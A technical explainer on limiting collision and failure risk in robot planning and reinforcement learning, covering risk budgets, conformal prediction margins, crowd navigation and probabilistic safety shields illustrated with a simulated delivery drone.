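A planner can automatically find a good way to divide the risk among steps. Iterative risk allocation, which Ono and Williams proposed in 2008, starts with equal shares and solves the planning problem. It then takes risk from steps that don't use their full share, gives it to steps that are at their limit, and solves again. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) instead treats the shares as variables in the planning problem. Its planner also chooses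 how firmly the vehicle corrects deviations from the plan, because firmer corrections keep the vehicle's position less uncertain but use more control effort. The demonstration was simple, with a simulated vehicle in a two-dimensional region and at most one obstacle.

If the errors at different steps are independent, adding up the risks only slightly overestimates the total. Splitting a 1% limit equally across the steps then gives a true risk of 0.995%. If the errors all come from one lasting cause, like the drone's miscalibrated compass, the true risk is only 0.05%, and the robot keeps 1.65 metres from the wall when 1.16 metres would be enough to meet the 1% limit.

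Some recent planners do not limit the total collision risk over the whole horizon. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) sets the same limit on the probability of hitting any obstacle at each time step. A 1% limit could therefore allow a collision probability of up to 20% over 20 steps. The planner also assumes that obstacles are independent given its predictions, which is doubtful for two people walking together.

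### Counting the risk already taken

A planner that replans at every step might also reset its risk allowance each time. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a racetrack on which a car must take two sharp curves with a total crash probability of at most 10%. The first curve carries a 10% chance of a crash at 100 mph, the second carries a 10% chance at 90 mph, and both are safe at 70 mph. The best initial plan is to take the first curve at 100 and the second at 70. If the car survives the first curve, the planner replans with a new 10% allowance and takes the second at 90, so the total chance of a crash is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. In the worst case, a planner that resets its allowance exceeds the intended limit by a factor equal to the number of steps in its horizon.

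Surviving a risk does not refund it. If the first curve has crash probability *r*₁ and the second has *r*₂, the total is *r*₁ + (1 − *r*₁)*r*₂. To keep that below Δ, the car needs

*r*₂ ≤ (Δ − *r*₁) / (1 − *r*₁)

If the car takes a 10% risk in the first curve, it uses up the whole limit and may take no risk in the second. If it takes a 4% risk in the first, it may take 6.25% in the second. This is slightly more than the 6% that subtraction gives, because in 4% of runs the car never reaches the second curve.

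Huang and colleagues use the simpler subtraction. Their planner starts with a risk budget, which the designer can also let grow by a fixed amount per step, so that the limit over *T* steps is a constant plus a rate times *T*. Before each move, the planner searches for the plan that best meets its objective while keeping the estimated risk within the budget. After choosing a control, it subtracts from the budget both the chance of a collision at the next step and the chance of a collision if the vehicle then had to make an emergency stop. With a budget of 1%, a move with a 0.2% collision risk and a 0.1% emergency-stop risk leaves 0.7%. The accounting is conservative because the planner subtracts the stopping risk at every step, whether or not the vehicle ever brakes.

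Most of the team worked at ISEE AI, which builds trucks for trailer yards, and the experiments come from that setting. In a simulated T-junction, a vehicle the size of a bus had to get past another one turning left, with a 1% limit on collision risk. The team compared the risk-budget planner with three others over 1,000 trials each.

| Planner | Collision rate | Average cost of the trip |
|---|---|---|
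| Plans once and never replans | 0.7% | 24.68 |
| Replans, assuming it will learn nothing more | 0.1% | 24.18 |
| Replans, assuming it will observe what is most likely | 1.5% | 23.87 |
| Risk budget | 1.0% | 24.02 |

The risk-budget planner used exactly the risk the limit allowed. The planner that counted on likely observations exceeded the limit, but only by about one standard error (1.5% ± 0.4%), so the collision count alone is weak evidence against it. The costs of all four planners are within about 3% of one another.

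A second simulation had three tractor-trailers and a risk limit of one in a million, which the team equates to roughly one collision per year of operation. The approaching truck had a 70% chance of turning right and a 30% chance of going straight. The risk-budget planner's cost was 9.6% lower than that of the planner that replans but assumes it will get no new information. No planner had a collision in 1,000 trials, but that is too few trials to confirm a one-in-a-million limit, since zero collisions in 1,000 trials rules out only rates above about 0.3%.

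The team also ran the planner on a real 12-tonne truck, which turned into an aisle while avoiding simulated trucks. It replanned 20 times a second with a starting risk budget of one in 100,000 and an allowance of one in a million per step. If the planner adds that allowance at every replan, as in the published algorithm, the risk limit after an hour of driving is about 7%.

### When no plan meets the limit

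A planner with a hard risk limit can reach a state where no sequence of controls satisfies the limit. Suppose the robot has entered the gap beside the van when a cyclist turns in at the far end. Driving on, stopping and reversing may all exceed the remaining risk budget. A short planning horizon can cause the same problem even when nothing unexpected happens, because the planner may not account for an obstacle until it is too late to brake.

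A planner is recursively feasible if having a feasible plan now guarantees that it will have one at the next step. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) sets out the standard way to prove this for mobile robots. The plan must end in a set of states where a known controller can keep the robot safe, much like the braking drone's controlled invariant set. The planner also tightens every obstacle constraint enough to absorb the worst disturbance and measurement error. The rest of the old plan, extended by the known controller, is then a feasible plan at the next step. The proof needs firm bounds on how far things can deviate from what the planner predicts, and such bounds are seldom available for pedestrians.

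Huang and colleagues achieve something similar with probabilities. Because the risk budget already covers an emergency stop after the next move, the vehicle can always brake without exceeding its risk limit. This depends on their definition of a collision, which excludes collisions that happen while the vehicle is stationary. That is reasonable in a trailer yard, but stopping is itself dangerous in some places, as a later section on robotaxis describes.

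Other planners loosen the constraint when they cannot meet it, for example by penalizing violations heavily instead of forbidding them. They then always produce an action, but they exceed the limit in the states where it matters most.

### Searching over what the vehicle will learn

The planners above choose a sequence of controls as if the vehicle would see nothing more until the end of the horizon. This makes them overcautious, since a real vehicle can wait to see which way an oncoming truck turns. Allowing for later observations makes the problem a chance-constrained POMDP, whose solution is a policy that chooses controls based on what the vehicle has seen. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so practical solvers approximate it. RAO\*, which Santana and colleagues published in 2016, searches through the reachable beliefs and estimates the risk of each branch, but it requires finite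 sets of states, actions and observations.

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach behind AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, to larger problems. Before each decision, the planner builds a tree of possible futures by repeatedly simulating an action, an observation and the updated belief, and it concentrates its simulations on promising branches. Following every branch to the end of the run would take too long, so a neural network uses the mean and spread of the belief to estimate the future reward, the most promising actions and the probability of failure. It learns to estimate the probability of failure from practice runs, in which every step leading up to a failure is labeled "failed".

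Inside the tree, the planner combines the immediate failure risk *p* with the estimated later risk *p*′ as *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*′, optionally giving less weight to the later risk. An action with a 1% immediate risk and a 2% later risk has a combined risk of 2.98%. The planner picks the action with the highest expected reward among those whose combined risk is below the limit.

The failure estimates may all lie above the limit, so the planner adjusts the limit separately for each belief. If the estimate for the latest action exceeds the limit, the limit rises by a step size times (1 − Δ). Otherwise it falls by the step size times Δ. With a target Δ of 1%, an increase is 99 times as large as a decrease. The planner also keeps the limit at least as high as the lowest estimate among the actions it has tried, so that at least one of them is always available.

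Moss and colleagues tested the planner on three problems, with 100 runs each, and compared it with a version that used a fixed risk limit. In the localisation task, an agent on a line must stop at the origin, but its sensor works well only some distance away, so it must first go there to find out where it is. The second task, involving aircraft, is a simplified version of ACAS X. In the third, the planner injects carbon dioxide into underground rock, and any leak counts as a failure.

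| Task | Target failure probability | Failures, adjusted limit | Failures, fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | 1% | 1% | 66% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Carbon dioxide storage | 5% | 5% | 69% |

Surprisingly, a stricter rule fails more often. One likely reason is that when every action breaks a fixed limit, the selection formula scores them all as zero and cannot distinguish a slightly risky action from a disastrous one. Moss and colleagues also compared ConstrainedZero with its predecessor BetaZero, which subtracts a penalty for failure from the reward. On the localisation task, ConstrainedZero did better than BetaZero at every penalty they tried from 10 to 1,000, and it needed only the target.

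These results are encouraging but do not guarantee safety. The adjustment rule controls how often the estimates exceed the moving limit, not how often the system fails. The limit the planner applies can rise above the target but never drop below it. 100 runs without a collision are also consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3%, three times the target.

A plan can also meet a chance constraint on average and still put the robot in serious danger after some observations. Suppose a robot will receive one of ten equally likely sensor readings. After nine of them the plan is safe, and after the tenth it has a 10% chance of a collision. The average risk is 1%, so the plan meets a 1% limit. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023) makes this criticism and proposes a constraint on the beliefs themselves.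 In at least a stated share of possible futures, the robot must be safe with high probability under every belief it holds. If that share is 100% and the required safety is 99%, the planner rejects the example plan. RAO\* partly deals with the problem by applying its constraint again from each later belief, but its test for discarding actions can let unsafe ones through, so it has to check the remaining actions again. In simulations, Zhitnikov and Indelman's algorithms ran much faster than a chance-constrained baseline and had about as many collisions.

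### The freezing robot

All these planners need a forecast of where other people will be, and forecasts quickly become less certain the further ahead they look. Suppose a robot predicts that each person will keep walking at the same velocity, and the standard deviation of its error grows by 0.3 metres per second, reaching 1.5 metres after five seconds. With the 0.05% share from the earlier example, the robot must then stay 4.9 metres from each person's expected position, so it can plan a path between two people only if they will be almost 10 metres apart. In a busy canteen, no path between people meets this requirement, so the robot stops or swerves around the edge of the room.

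Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing robot problem in 2010. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that the main cause is the robot's failure to expect cooperation. People get through dense crowds because they make room for one another. Forecasting each person's path more precisely helps in a sparse crowd, but even if the robot knew every path exactly, a group walking towards it shoulder to shoulder would leave no gap, and it would have to go around them. In one run in a canteen, a robot that did not expect people to make room tried to keep out of everyone's way and hit the wall.

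Trautman's answer was to predict the robot and the people together. His model starts with a separate probability distribution over the future path of each person and of the robot, based on their movement so far and likely goals. It then lowers the probability of any combination in which two paths come too close together. In many of the combinations that remain likely, the robot moves forward and someone steps slightly aside. The robot follows its own path from a likely combination.

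*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) makes a case for cooperation between robots and people, based on 488 runs at lunchtime in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, where overhead cameras tracked the diners. The cooperative planner performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control, in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. A planner that forecast each person separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one. A planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre. The experiment was unusual in using real crowds, but it took place in a single building. The method also puts no limit on the probability of a collision.

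Later robots use the same idea in different forms. *Deploying SICNav in the Field* (Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that solves for the robot's path and people's reactions to it in one optimisation. The robot covered nearly 7 kilometres in two hours in unfamiliar indoor and outdoor places. In *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the robot joins a group of pedestrians heading in a suitable direction and follows behind them. In simulations it froze less often than the planners it was compared with, whether the simulated people replayed recorded paths or reacted to the robot. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) has the robot estimate how cooperative each pedestrian is and learn how far ahead to plan in crowds of different density. Planning less far ahead keeps the range of predicted movements narrow but leaves less time to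 react.

A robot that expects people to cooperate by stepping aside will drive towards someone who is looking at a phone and may not notice it. Planners that model people's reactions tend to work better in practice than those that do not, but they have rarely come with a proven limit on the risk.

### Widening a forecast when it fails

A robot can also avoid needless caution by keeping its forecasts narrow until people do something unexpected. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues developed this method, which they call confidence-aware prediction, in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018). The robot has a model of what a person is trying to do, such as reach a door, and as the person moves, it uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of how well that model explains their movements.

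Suppose the person can step towards the door, to the left or to the right. If the model is good, they step towards the door with probability 98.7% and to each side with probability 0.7%. If the model is poor, all three steps are equally likely. The robot starts 90% confident that the model is good, so it predicts a step towards the door with probability 92%. The person then steps left, perhaps to avoid a wet patch of floor. The robot's confidence in the model falls to 15%, and its forecast of a step towards the door falls to 43%. The region the robot must avoid immediately grows in all directions. After three ordinary steps towards the door, the robot's confidence returns to about 82%.

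Fisac and colleagues combined these forecasts with a worst-case bound on how far their quadcopter could stray from its planned path, and flew it around a walking person. The combination limits the collision probability, but the limit is only as good as the human model and its possible confidence levels. The forecast also widens only after the person moves unexpectedly, so the robot needs enough distance to respond. The method does not address Trautman's case of the shoulder-to-shoulder group, where the robot has no way through even though the forecasts are right.

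### Conformal prediction: a margin from past errors

The margins described so far rely on a model of the errors, such as a normal distribution with a known spread. Conformal prediction sets them from a record of past errors instead. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) combines this method with model predictive control.

1. Collect recordings of how people move in the place where the robot will work. Train a predictor on some of them and set aside the other *k* for calibration.
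2. Run the predictor on each calibration recording and measure the distance between the forecast and the person's actual position.
3. Sort these *k* errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (*k* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the permitted failure probability. This error becomes the radius.
4. During the run, forecast where a person will be and draw a circle with this radius around the forecast.
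5. Plan a path that stays outside the circle by the required safety distance.

With 99 calibration recordings and δ = 10%, the radius is the 90th smallest error. If the new person is like the recorded ones, their error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability 90%. This holds for any distribution of errors and any predictor, though a worse predictor makes the circle larger.

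Boole's inequality extends the guarantee to a whole run if each step uses a smaller δ, but this requires a lot of data. Splitting a limit of 1% evenly over 20 steps gives 0.05% per step, and the sorted list then has to contain at least 1,999 errors. With fewer, the formula selects a position beyond the end of the list and the radius is infinite.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in simulation. In a scene with three pedestrians and a 5% limit over 20 steps, the pedestrians stayed within the circles around all the forecasts made at the start in 498 of 500 test runs. The guarantee required only 475, so the margins were wider than necessary. Replanning lowered the average cost by 11% compared with a single plan made at the start, because forecasts for the near future are more accurate and need smaller margins.

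In the driving simulator CARLA, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians and broke the safety distance in 1 of 100 runs; the limit was 5. But the proof does not fully cover this experiment. The car drove for 60 steps, and the team had only enough data to calibrate for 30. They also used the smallest radius where several were available. The theorem assumes that a feasible plan exists at every step, but the team let the planner violate its constraint for a penalty so that it would always find a plan.

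*Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (2026) tests planners for a vehicle that must avoid a moving obstacle using deliberately biased forecasts. A planner that estimated the risk by sampling from those forecasts collided even when set to be very risk-averse. A conformal version, which corrected the estimate with data on actual outcomes, met the risk limit much more reliably. The limit applied to the average loss in the worst cases, so severe outcomes counted for more than mild ones.

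Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all the people the robot might meet. If the circles contain 99% of adults' movements and 60% of running children's, and one person in ten is a running child, the overall figure is 95%. A 95% guarantee would therefore hold even though the robot is unsafe around running children.

### When people react to the robot

The ranking argument works only if the new person is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that shuffling all of them together would not change the probabilities. To ensure this, Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's movements do not affect how people walk. They consider this assumption roughly true for a car that drives cautiously, but it is much less plausible for a robot that pushes through a crowd. Pedestrians who crossed in front of a slow car in the recordings may stop or jump back when the car accelerates.

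Recording new data does not solve the problem, because the new data change the radius, which changes the robot's path, which in turn changes how people move. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift, because the robot itself causes it, and gives conditions under which repeated recalibration converges.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a margin for the reaction before it happens. The robot begins with a radius large enough to be safe and makes many runs with the resulting plan. These runs show what radius *q* would have been enough for that plan. Since a smaller radius will alter the plan, and a different plan will alter people's paths, the next radius must exceed *q* by a bound on that alteration. If people's paths can shift by at most κ metres for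 each metre of change in the radius, the new radius must satisfy

*r*<sub>new</sub> = *q* + κ |*r*<sub>new</sub> − *r*<sub>old</sub>|

With an old radius of 2 metres, a measured *q* of 0.9 metres and κ = 0.25, the new radius is 1.12 metres. Reducing it directly to 0.9 metres would ignore the reaction. After the next set of runs, the robot can reduce the radius again.

The team simulated a pedestrian who moves away from a car, and the car's predictor ignored this reaction. They wanted 90% of the pedestrian's paths to stay within the predicted region. With the extra margin, the region's radius settled at about 0.78 metres and the target was met. A radius of about 0.54 metres, calibrated once and never updated, made the trip more efficient, but almost none of the paths stayed within the region. Recalibrating without the extra margin gave similarly poor coverage in the early rounds, though it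 recovered later. A path outside the region does not necessarily lead to a collision, and here the pedestrian always moved away from the car. The same error would be far more serious with a person who freezes or steps toward the car.

In a second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others, and the radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1. However, every method avoided all collisions, even those without the extra margin, because the other quadcopters had learned to keep clear. The simulation used κ = 0.6, although the proof that the radius converges requires κ below one third. The safety proof allows any κ below 1, but applying it to real pedestrians requires knowing κ, which means having a reliable upper bound on how strongly they respond to a vehicle.

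*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) handles the circularity within each decision. The robot proposes a plan, simulates how people would respond to it, recomputes the radius from those simulations and revises the plan. The radius therefore fits the plan the robot is about to follow, but the guarantee holds for real people only to the extent that the simulated people behave like them.

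Adaptive conformal prediction enlarges the circles after a miss and shrinks them slightly after a success, without modelling the reaction. ConstrainedZero makes the same kind of adjustment to its limit. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds such circles into a POMDP planner, which uses them to construct shields while it runs. The method tolerates changes in people's behaviour, but it controls only the share of misses over a long period, so a robot could meet that target even if its misses were concentrated in the few minutes after a school lets out.

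## Shields that limit the probability of failure: a simulated delivery drone

The planners in the previous section respect a risk limit because their designers built it into the search for a plan. Many agents have no such search. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a reward after each one and gradually shifts its policy towards the actions that earned more reward. A drone that learns this way has to try bad routes to find out that they are bad. Even after training, its policy is usually a neural network, with no proof that it avoids the closed zone. A shield checks each action before the drone carries it out, without changing the learning algorithm.

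### Blocking every action that could lead to failure

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning. Its version, which later papers call the classical shield, needs an exact statement of the safety property and a rough model of the agent's surroundings. The model lists the possible outcomes of each action without their probabilities.

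The designer computes the shield before the agent starts, treating the surroundings as an opponent who picks the outcome of every action:

1. Mark every state that breaks the safety property as dangerous.
2. Mark every state in which, whatever the agent does, the opponent can pick an outcome that is already marked.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more states.

The unmarked states form the winning region, and the shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie inside it. The winning region is a controlled invariant set, like the drone's set of positions and speeds with non-negative slack. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article from 2025, notes that computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

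Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre hot water tank. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and users draw off up to 1 litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent must learn when to fill the tank so that the heater uses little energy. The shield stops it from opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, enough to bring a tank at 94 to its limit. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve can open again. The model has 602 states and contains nothing about heating, which the agent learns for itself.

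A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe, so an engineer can add one to a finished agent without changing it. Replacing an action complicates learning, because the reward that follows results from the shield's action, not the agent's. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either punishing the agent for the action it proposed or giving that action the reward too. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training, since the agent may still propose unsafe actions.

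They prove that the classical shield is correct and interferes as little as possible. The agent starts in the winning region, every state there offers at least one allowed action, and every allowed action leads back into the region, so by induction the agent never fails. If the shield blocks an action, the opponent could respond to that action with outcomes that lead to failure whatever the agent does afterwards. A shield that allowed the action would therefore be unsafe in at least one world that fits the model. Both proofs depend on the model including everything that can really happen.

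### How a tiny risk empties the winning region

Like the worst-case planning in the first section, the classical shield ignores how likely an outcome is. If a gust could blow a drone beside the closed zone into it whatever the drone does, the shield marks that state as dangerous. It also marks any state from which wind could carry the drone to one already marked, unless some action rules that out. If a strong enough gust is possible everywhere, the whole map is marked and the shield allows no action. The designer then needs a fallback, such as landing or taking the least risky action.

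Where some risk-free action does exist, the classical shield insists on it, even if the alternative has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failure.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare risks instead. They model the surroundings as an MDP and calculate, for each action, the lowest failure probability the agent can still achieve after taking it. The shield allows action *a* if

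δ × risk(*a*) ≤ risk(safest action)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If the safest action has a risk of 1% and δ is 0.5, the shield allows every action with a risk of up to 2%. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. The safest action always passes, so the agent is never left without a choice.

Jansen and colleagues tested this threshold shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. They first learned how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes. The shield's model leaves out the dots because they do not affect safety. For a maze of the classic type, this reduces the model from about 10<sup>50</sup> states to about 10<sup>12</sup>. The shield looks only ten steps ahead, partly because errors in the learned model accumulate over longer periods. It calculates the risk from each ghost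 separately and combines the results as if the ghosts moved independently. Building the shield for the largest maze took about six hours on a single processor core.

| Maze size | Ghosts | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield | Average score, no shield | Average score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
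| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

These figures come from the agent's 300 training games. The shielded agent learned faster because it survived long enough to collect dots. With three or four ghosts, however, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep it from being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse, where a forklift had to avoid others in narrow corridors, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%.

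### Why a threshold on each action does not limit the total

The threshold shield rates each action as if the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, but nothing forces the agent to do so. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can lead to failure with high probability even though the shield allowed each one.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with a small MDP in which the failure probability over four steps must stay below 10%. A policy meets this limit if it takes a risky action B at most once. A shield could allow B whenever the limit is still achievable afterwards, allow B only if the agent has not taken it before, or never allow it. The paper favours the first option, because counting earlier uses of B makes a shield more conservative and harder to compute. It accepts that the agent may then take B at every step. If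 B fails with probability 10% each time, the total failure probability over four steps is 34%.

Heck and colleagues prove, using a separate small MDP for each mistake, that the threshold shield can block harmless actions as well as allow ones that break the limit. Suppose the limit for a flight is 10%, one action carries a 5% risk, and another carries none. Neither action can break the limit, but the shield blocks the 5% action for every δ above 0, because δ × 5% is more than zero. Now suppose the safest action has a 10% risk and another has a 15% risk. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the riskier action because half of 15% is less than 10%, even though that action alone breaks the limit.

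### A shield that keeps a record of past risks

Heck and colleagues begin with an example of two successive choices, which fits the delivery drone. The flight has two legs, and on each leg the drone can take a safe route or a shortcut with a 10% chance of a crash. The landing that follows has an unavoidable 10% risk of failure. The operator wants the overall probability of failure to be at most 20%.

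A drone that takes no shortcut fails only if its landing fails, which happens with probability 10%. Taking one shortcut raises the probability of failure to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, and taking two raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 27.1%. The drone may therefore take either shortcut but not both.

The threshold shield cannot express this rule. On each leg, taking the shortcut and then flying as safely as possible has a risk of 19%, while the safe route has a risk of 10%. The shield therefore allows both shortcuts if δ is below about 0.53, which lets the drone's risk reach 27.1%, and blocks both if δ is higher. A shield that keeps no record of the flight could meet the limit by allowing the shortcut on one leg chosen in advance, but it would block a drone that tried to take only the other shortcut.

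Keeping a running total of the risk taken, like the truck planner's risk budget in the previous section, solves this problem for the two-leg flight. It stops working when chance decides which choices the drone faces.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues call a shield *safe* if every agent meets the limit once the shield has corrected its choices, and *permissive* if it never changes any choice of an agent whose policy already meets the limit. The classical shield has both properties when the limit is zero. Their central theorem is that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP for which no shield has both.

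The proof works with a limit of 50%. Suppose the wind carries the drone into North Street or South Street, each with probability one half. On either street it can take a detour, which is safe, or a shortcut, which ends in a certain crash. The five states are the start, the two streets, the crash and the safe arrival. Three policies matter:

- An agent that takes the shortcut only on North Street crashes in half of its flights and meets the limit.
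- An agent that takes it only on South Street also crashes in half of its flights and meets the limit.
- An agent that takes it on both streets always crashes.

Suppose the drone is on North Street and proposes the shortcut. If the shield blocks it, the shield is not permissive, because it interferes with the agent that takes the shortcut only on North Street. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the shortcut on South Street, or the agent that always takes the shortcut would crash every time. But blocking it there interferes with the agent that takes the shortcut only on South Street. Every shield therefore fails one of the two requirements.

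The same conflict arises when the limit is small. Suppose the drone has a 0.5% chance of crashing immediately, a 0.5% chance of reaching each of the two streets, and otherwise arrives safely. Taking one shortcut raises the total chance of a crash to 1% and taking both raises it to 1.5%, so a limit of 1% allows either shortcut but not both.

The failure probability depends on the agent's whole policy, but the shield observes only one flight. To decide correctly on North Street, it would need information about what the agent would have done on South Street. This problem does not arise with a limit of zero, because one risky action that the agent might take is enough to break the limit. An operator with access to the agent's full policy could calculate its failure probability directly, but that is hard for a large neural network, and the operator would have to repeat the calculation whenever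 the agent learns something.

### Giving up part of one guarantee

Since no shield can fully satisfy both properties, a designer has to choose where to compromise. Heck and colleagues define two shields that differ in how they count flights that could have happened but did not.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible in every situation that did not arise. For each choice so far, it calculates how much the choice raised the failure probability above the lowest achievable at that point, and multiplies this increase by the probability of reaching that point. It allows the next choice if the sum of these products stays within a budget, which is the limit on failure probability minus the lowest failure probability achievable at the start.

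In the two-leg flight the budget is 20% − 10% = 10%. The first shortcut adds 19% − 10% = 9% to the failure probability, so the shield allows it. The second would add another 9%, multiplied by the 90% chance that the drone is still flying, which would bring the total to 17.1%. That is over the budget, so the shield sends the drone along the safe route instead, and the flight's failure probability is 19%.

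In the two-street example, the optimistic shield lets an agent that always takes the shortcut crash on every flight, even though the limit on the probability of a crash is 50%. A flight has a 50% chance of being on North Street, where the shortcut is certain to cause a crash, so the shortcut adds 50% × 100% = 50% to that flight's total and the shield allows it. The calculation is the same on South Street, because that flight's total includes nothing from North Street. The optimistic shield is permissive, but it guarantees only that each flight, taken alone, could have come from an agent that meets the limit.

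The pessimistic shield instead assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible wherever the shield has not observed it. It adds up how much the agent's choices have already reduced the worst-case failure probability, and allows a risky choice only once this total is large enough to meet the limit even with the worst behaviour elsewhere. For the two-leg flight, the worst-case probability is 27.1%, so the drone must first reduce it by 7.1 percentage points. The shield blocks a shortcut on the first leg because it would not reduce this probability. The safe route reduces it by 8.1 points, after which the shield allows the shortcut on the second leg.

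On the two streets, the pessimistic shield blocks both shortcuts because taking both would push the probability of failure over the limit. This shield is always safe, but it can interfere with a harmless agent as long as a dangerous agent could have made the same choices so far.

Saturated shields lie between these two. A saturated shield is safe, but allowing one more policy would make it unsafe. On the two streets, one saturated shield allows the shortcut on North Street only, and another allows it on South Street only. Others divide the risk, for example by allowing an agent to take the shortcut with a probability of up to 30% on North Street and up to 70% on South Street. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists. There is usually more than one, and none allows everything that another allows, so someone has to decide where the agent may take risks.

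### Building a safe shield from an agent's own choices

Heck and colleagues base this decision on what a particular agent tries to do. Their offline shield starts as the classical shield, which allows only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the agent's choices, each recorded with the history that led to it. For each entry, it calculates the highest failure probability that any agent could reach if the shield allowed this choice along with those it already allows. This is another backward calculation, which uses the riskiest allowed choice at each point in a flight that the log covers and the lowest achievable risk everywhere else. The shield adds the choice only if the result is within the limit.

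If the log for the two streets begins with a shortcut on North Street, the worst case becomes 50% and the shield accepts the shortcut. A shortcut on South Street would then raise the worst case to 100%, so the shield rejects it. If the South Street shortcut comes first, the shield accepts it and rejects the one on North Street. An unimportant choice early in the log can therefore use up the allowed risk and make the shield reject a more valuable choice later.

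The online shield needs no log in advance. During the first flight it acts as a classical shield while it records what the agent proposes. After the flight it adds whichever of these choices keep the worst case within the limit, and it uses the enlarged shield on the next flight. The agent usually has to propose a risky choice twice before it can take it, because the shield blocks the choice the first time and may allow it from the next flight on.

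Updating the shield during a flight breaks the guarantee, even if the calculation already shows that the new choice is acceptable and each version of the shield is safe. Suppose every flight starts with the classical shield. On a flight that reaches North Street, the agent proposes the shortcut, the update accepts it because the worst-case probability of a crash is 50%, and the drone crashes. On a flight that reaches South Street, the update accepts the shortcut there for the same reason. No single version of the shield allows both shortcuts, but the agent takes one on every flight and always crashes. In effect, the shield depends on where the wind has already taken the drone. Updating between flights avoids this because the shield is fixed before the wind determines which street the drone reaches.

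Even a correct shield of this kind limits only the average probability of failure across flights, a weakness that Zhitnikov and Indelman criticised in chance constraints. Once it has accepted the shortcut on North Street, it will let every drone that reaches that street crash, as long as half of the flights go elsewhere.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) enforces a strict limit in a different way, by adding information to the state of the MDP and restricting the agent's actions in the enlarged model. The method guarantees safety during and after training if the designer knows the probabilities that matter for safety.

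### The delivery drone and three other models

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four small models. In the corridor model, an agent must cross a grid of 15 cells, some of them slippery, without falling into a pit. In the power management model, an agent serves as many incoming requests as it can before a battery runs out. In the other two, delivery drones on grids of 13 × 8 and 21 × 15 cells must reach their target cells while avoiding fixed obstacles and a zone where they can collide with other drones. The smaller drone model has 1,859 states and the larger about 87,000.

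Each model had three agents. The greedy agent was trained to maximise reward without regard to safety, the timid agent was trained with rewards that favour safe choices, and the third agent acted at random. The limits on the probability of failure were 5%, 10% and 20% for the corridor and 1%, 5% and 20% for the other models. The researchers built each offline shield from a million steps of the agent's behaviour, in episodes of 50 steps. They then measured the probability of failure with the shield in place and the shield's permissiveness, which is the average share of the agent's choices that it allowed.

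In all four models, some policy never fails, so the lowest achievable risk at the start is zero. The original threshold shield, which multiplies risks by δ, then blocks every risky choice and behaves exactly like the classical shield. The researchers therefore also tested an additive version, which compares the difference between an action's risk and the lowest available risk with a fixed threshold. The table gives some of the results, with each pair showing the failure probability and then the share of choices allowed.

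| Model, agent and limit | Failure with no shield | Classical | Additive threshold | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy, 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10.0%, 20% | 10.0%, 20% |
| Power management, greedy, 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | **47.9%**, 100% | 4.7%, 84% | 5.0%, 85% |
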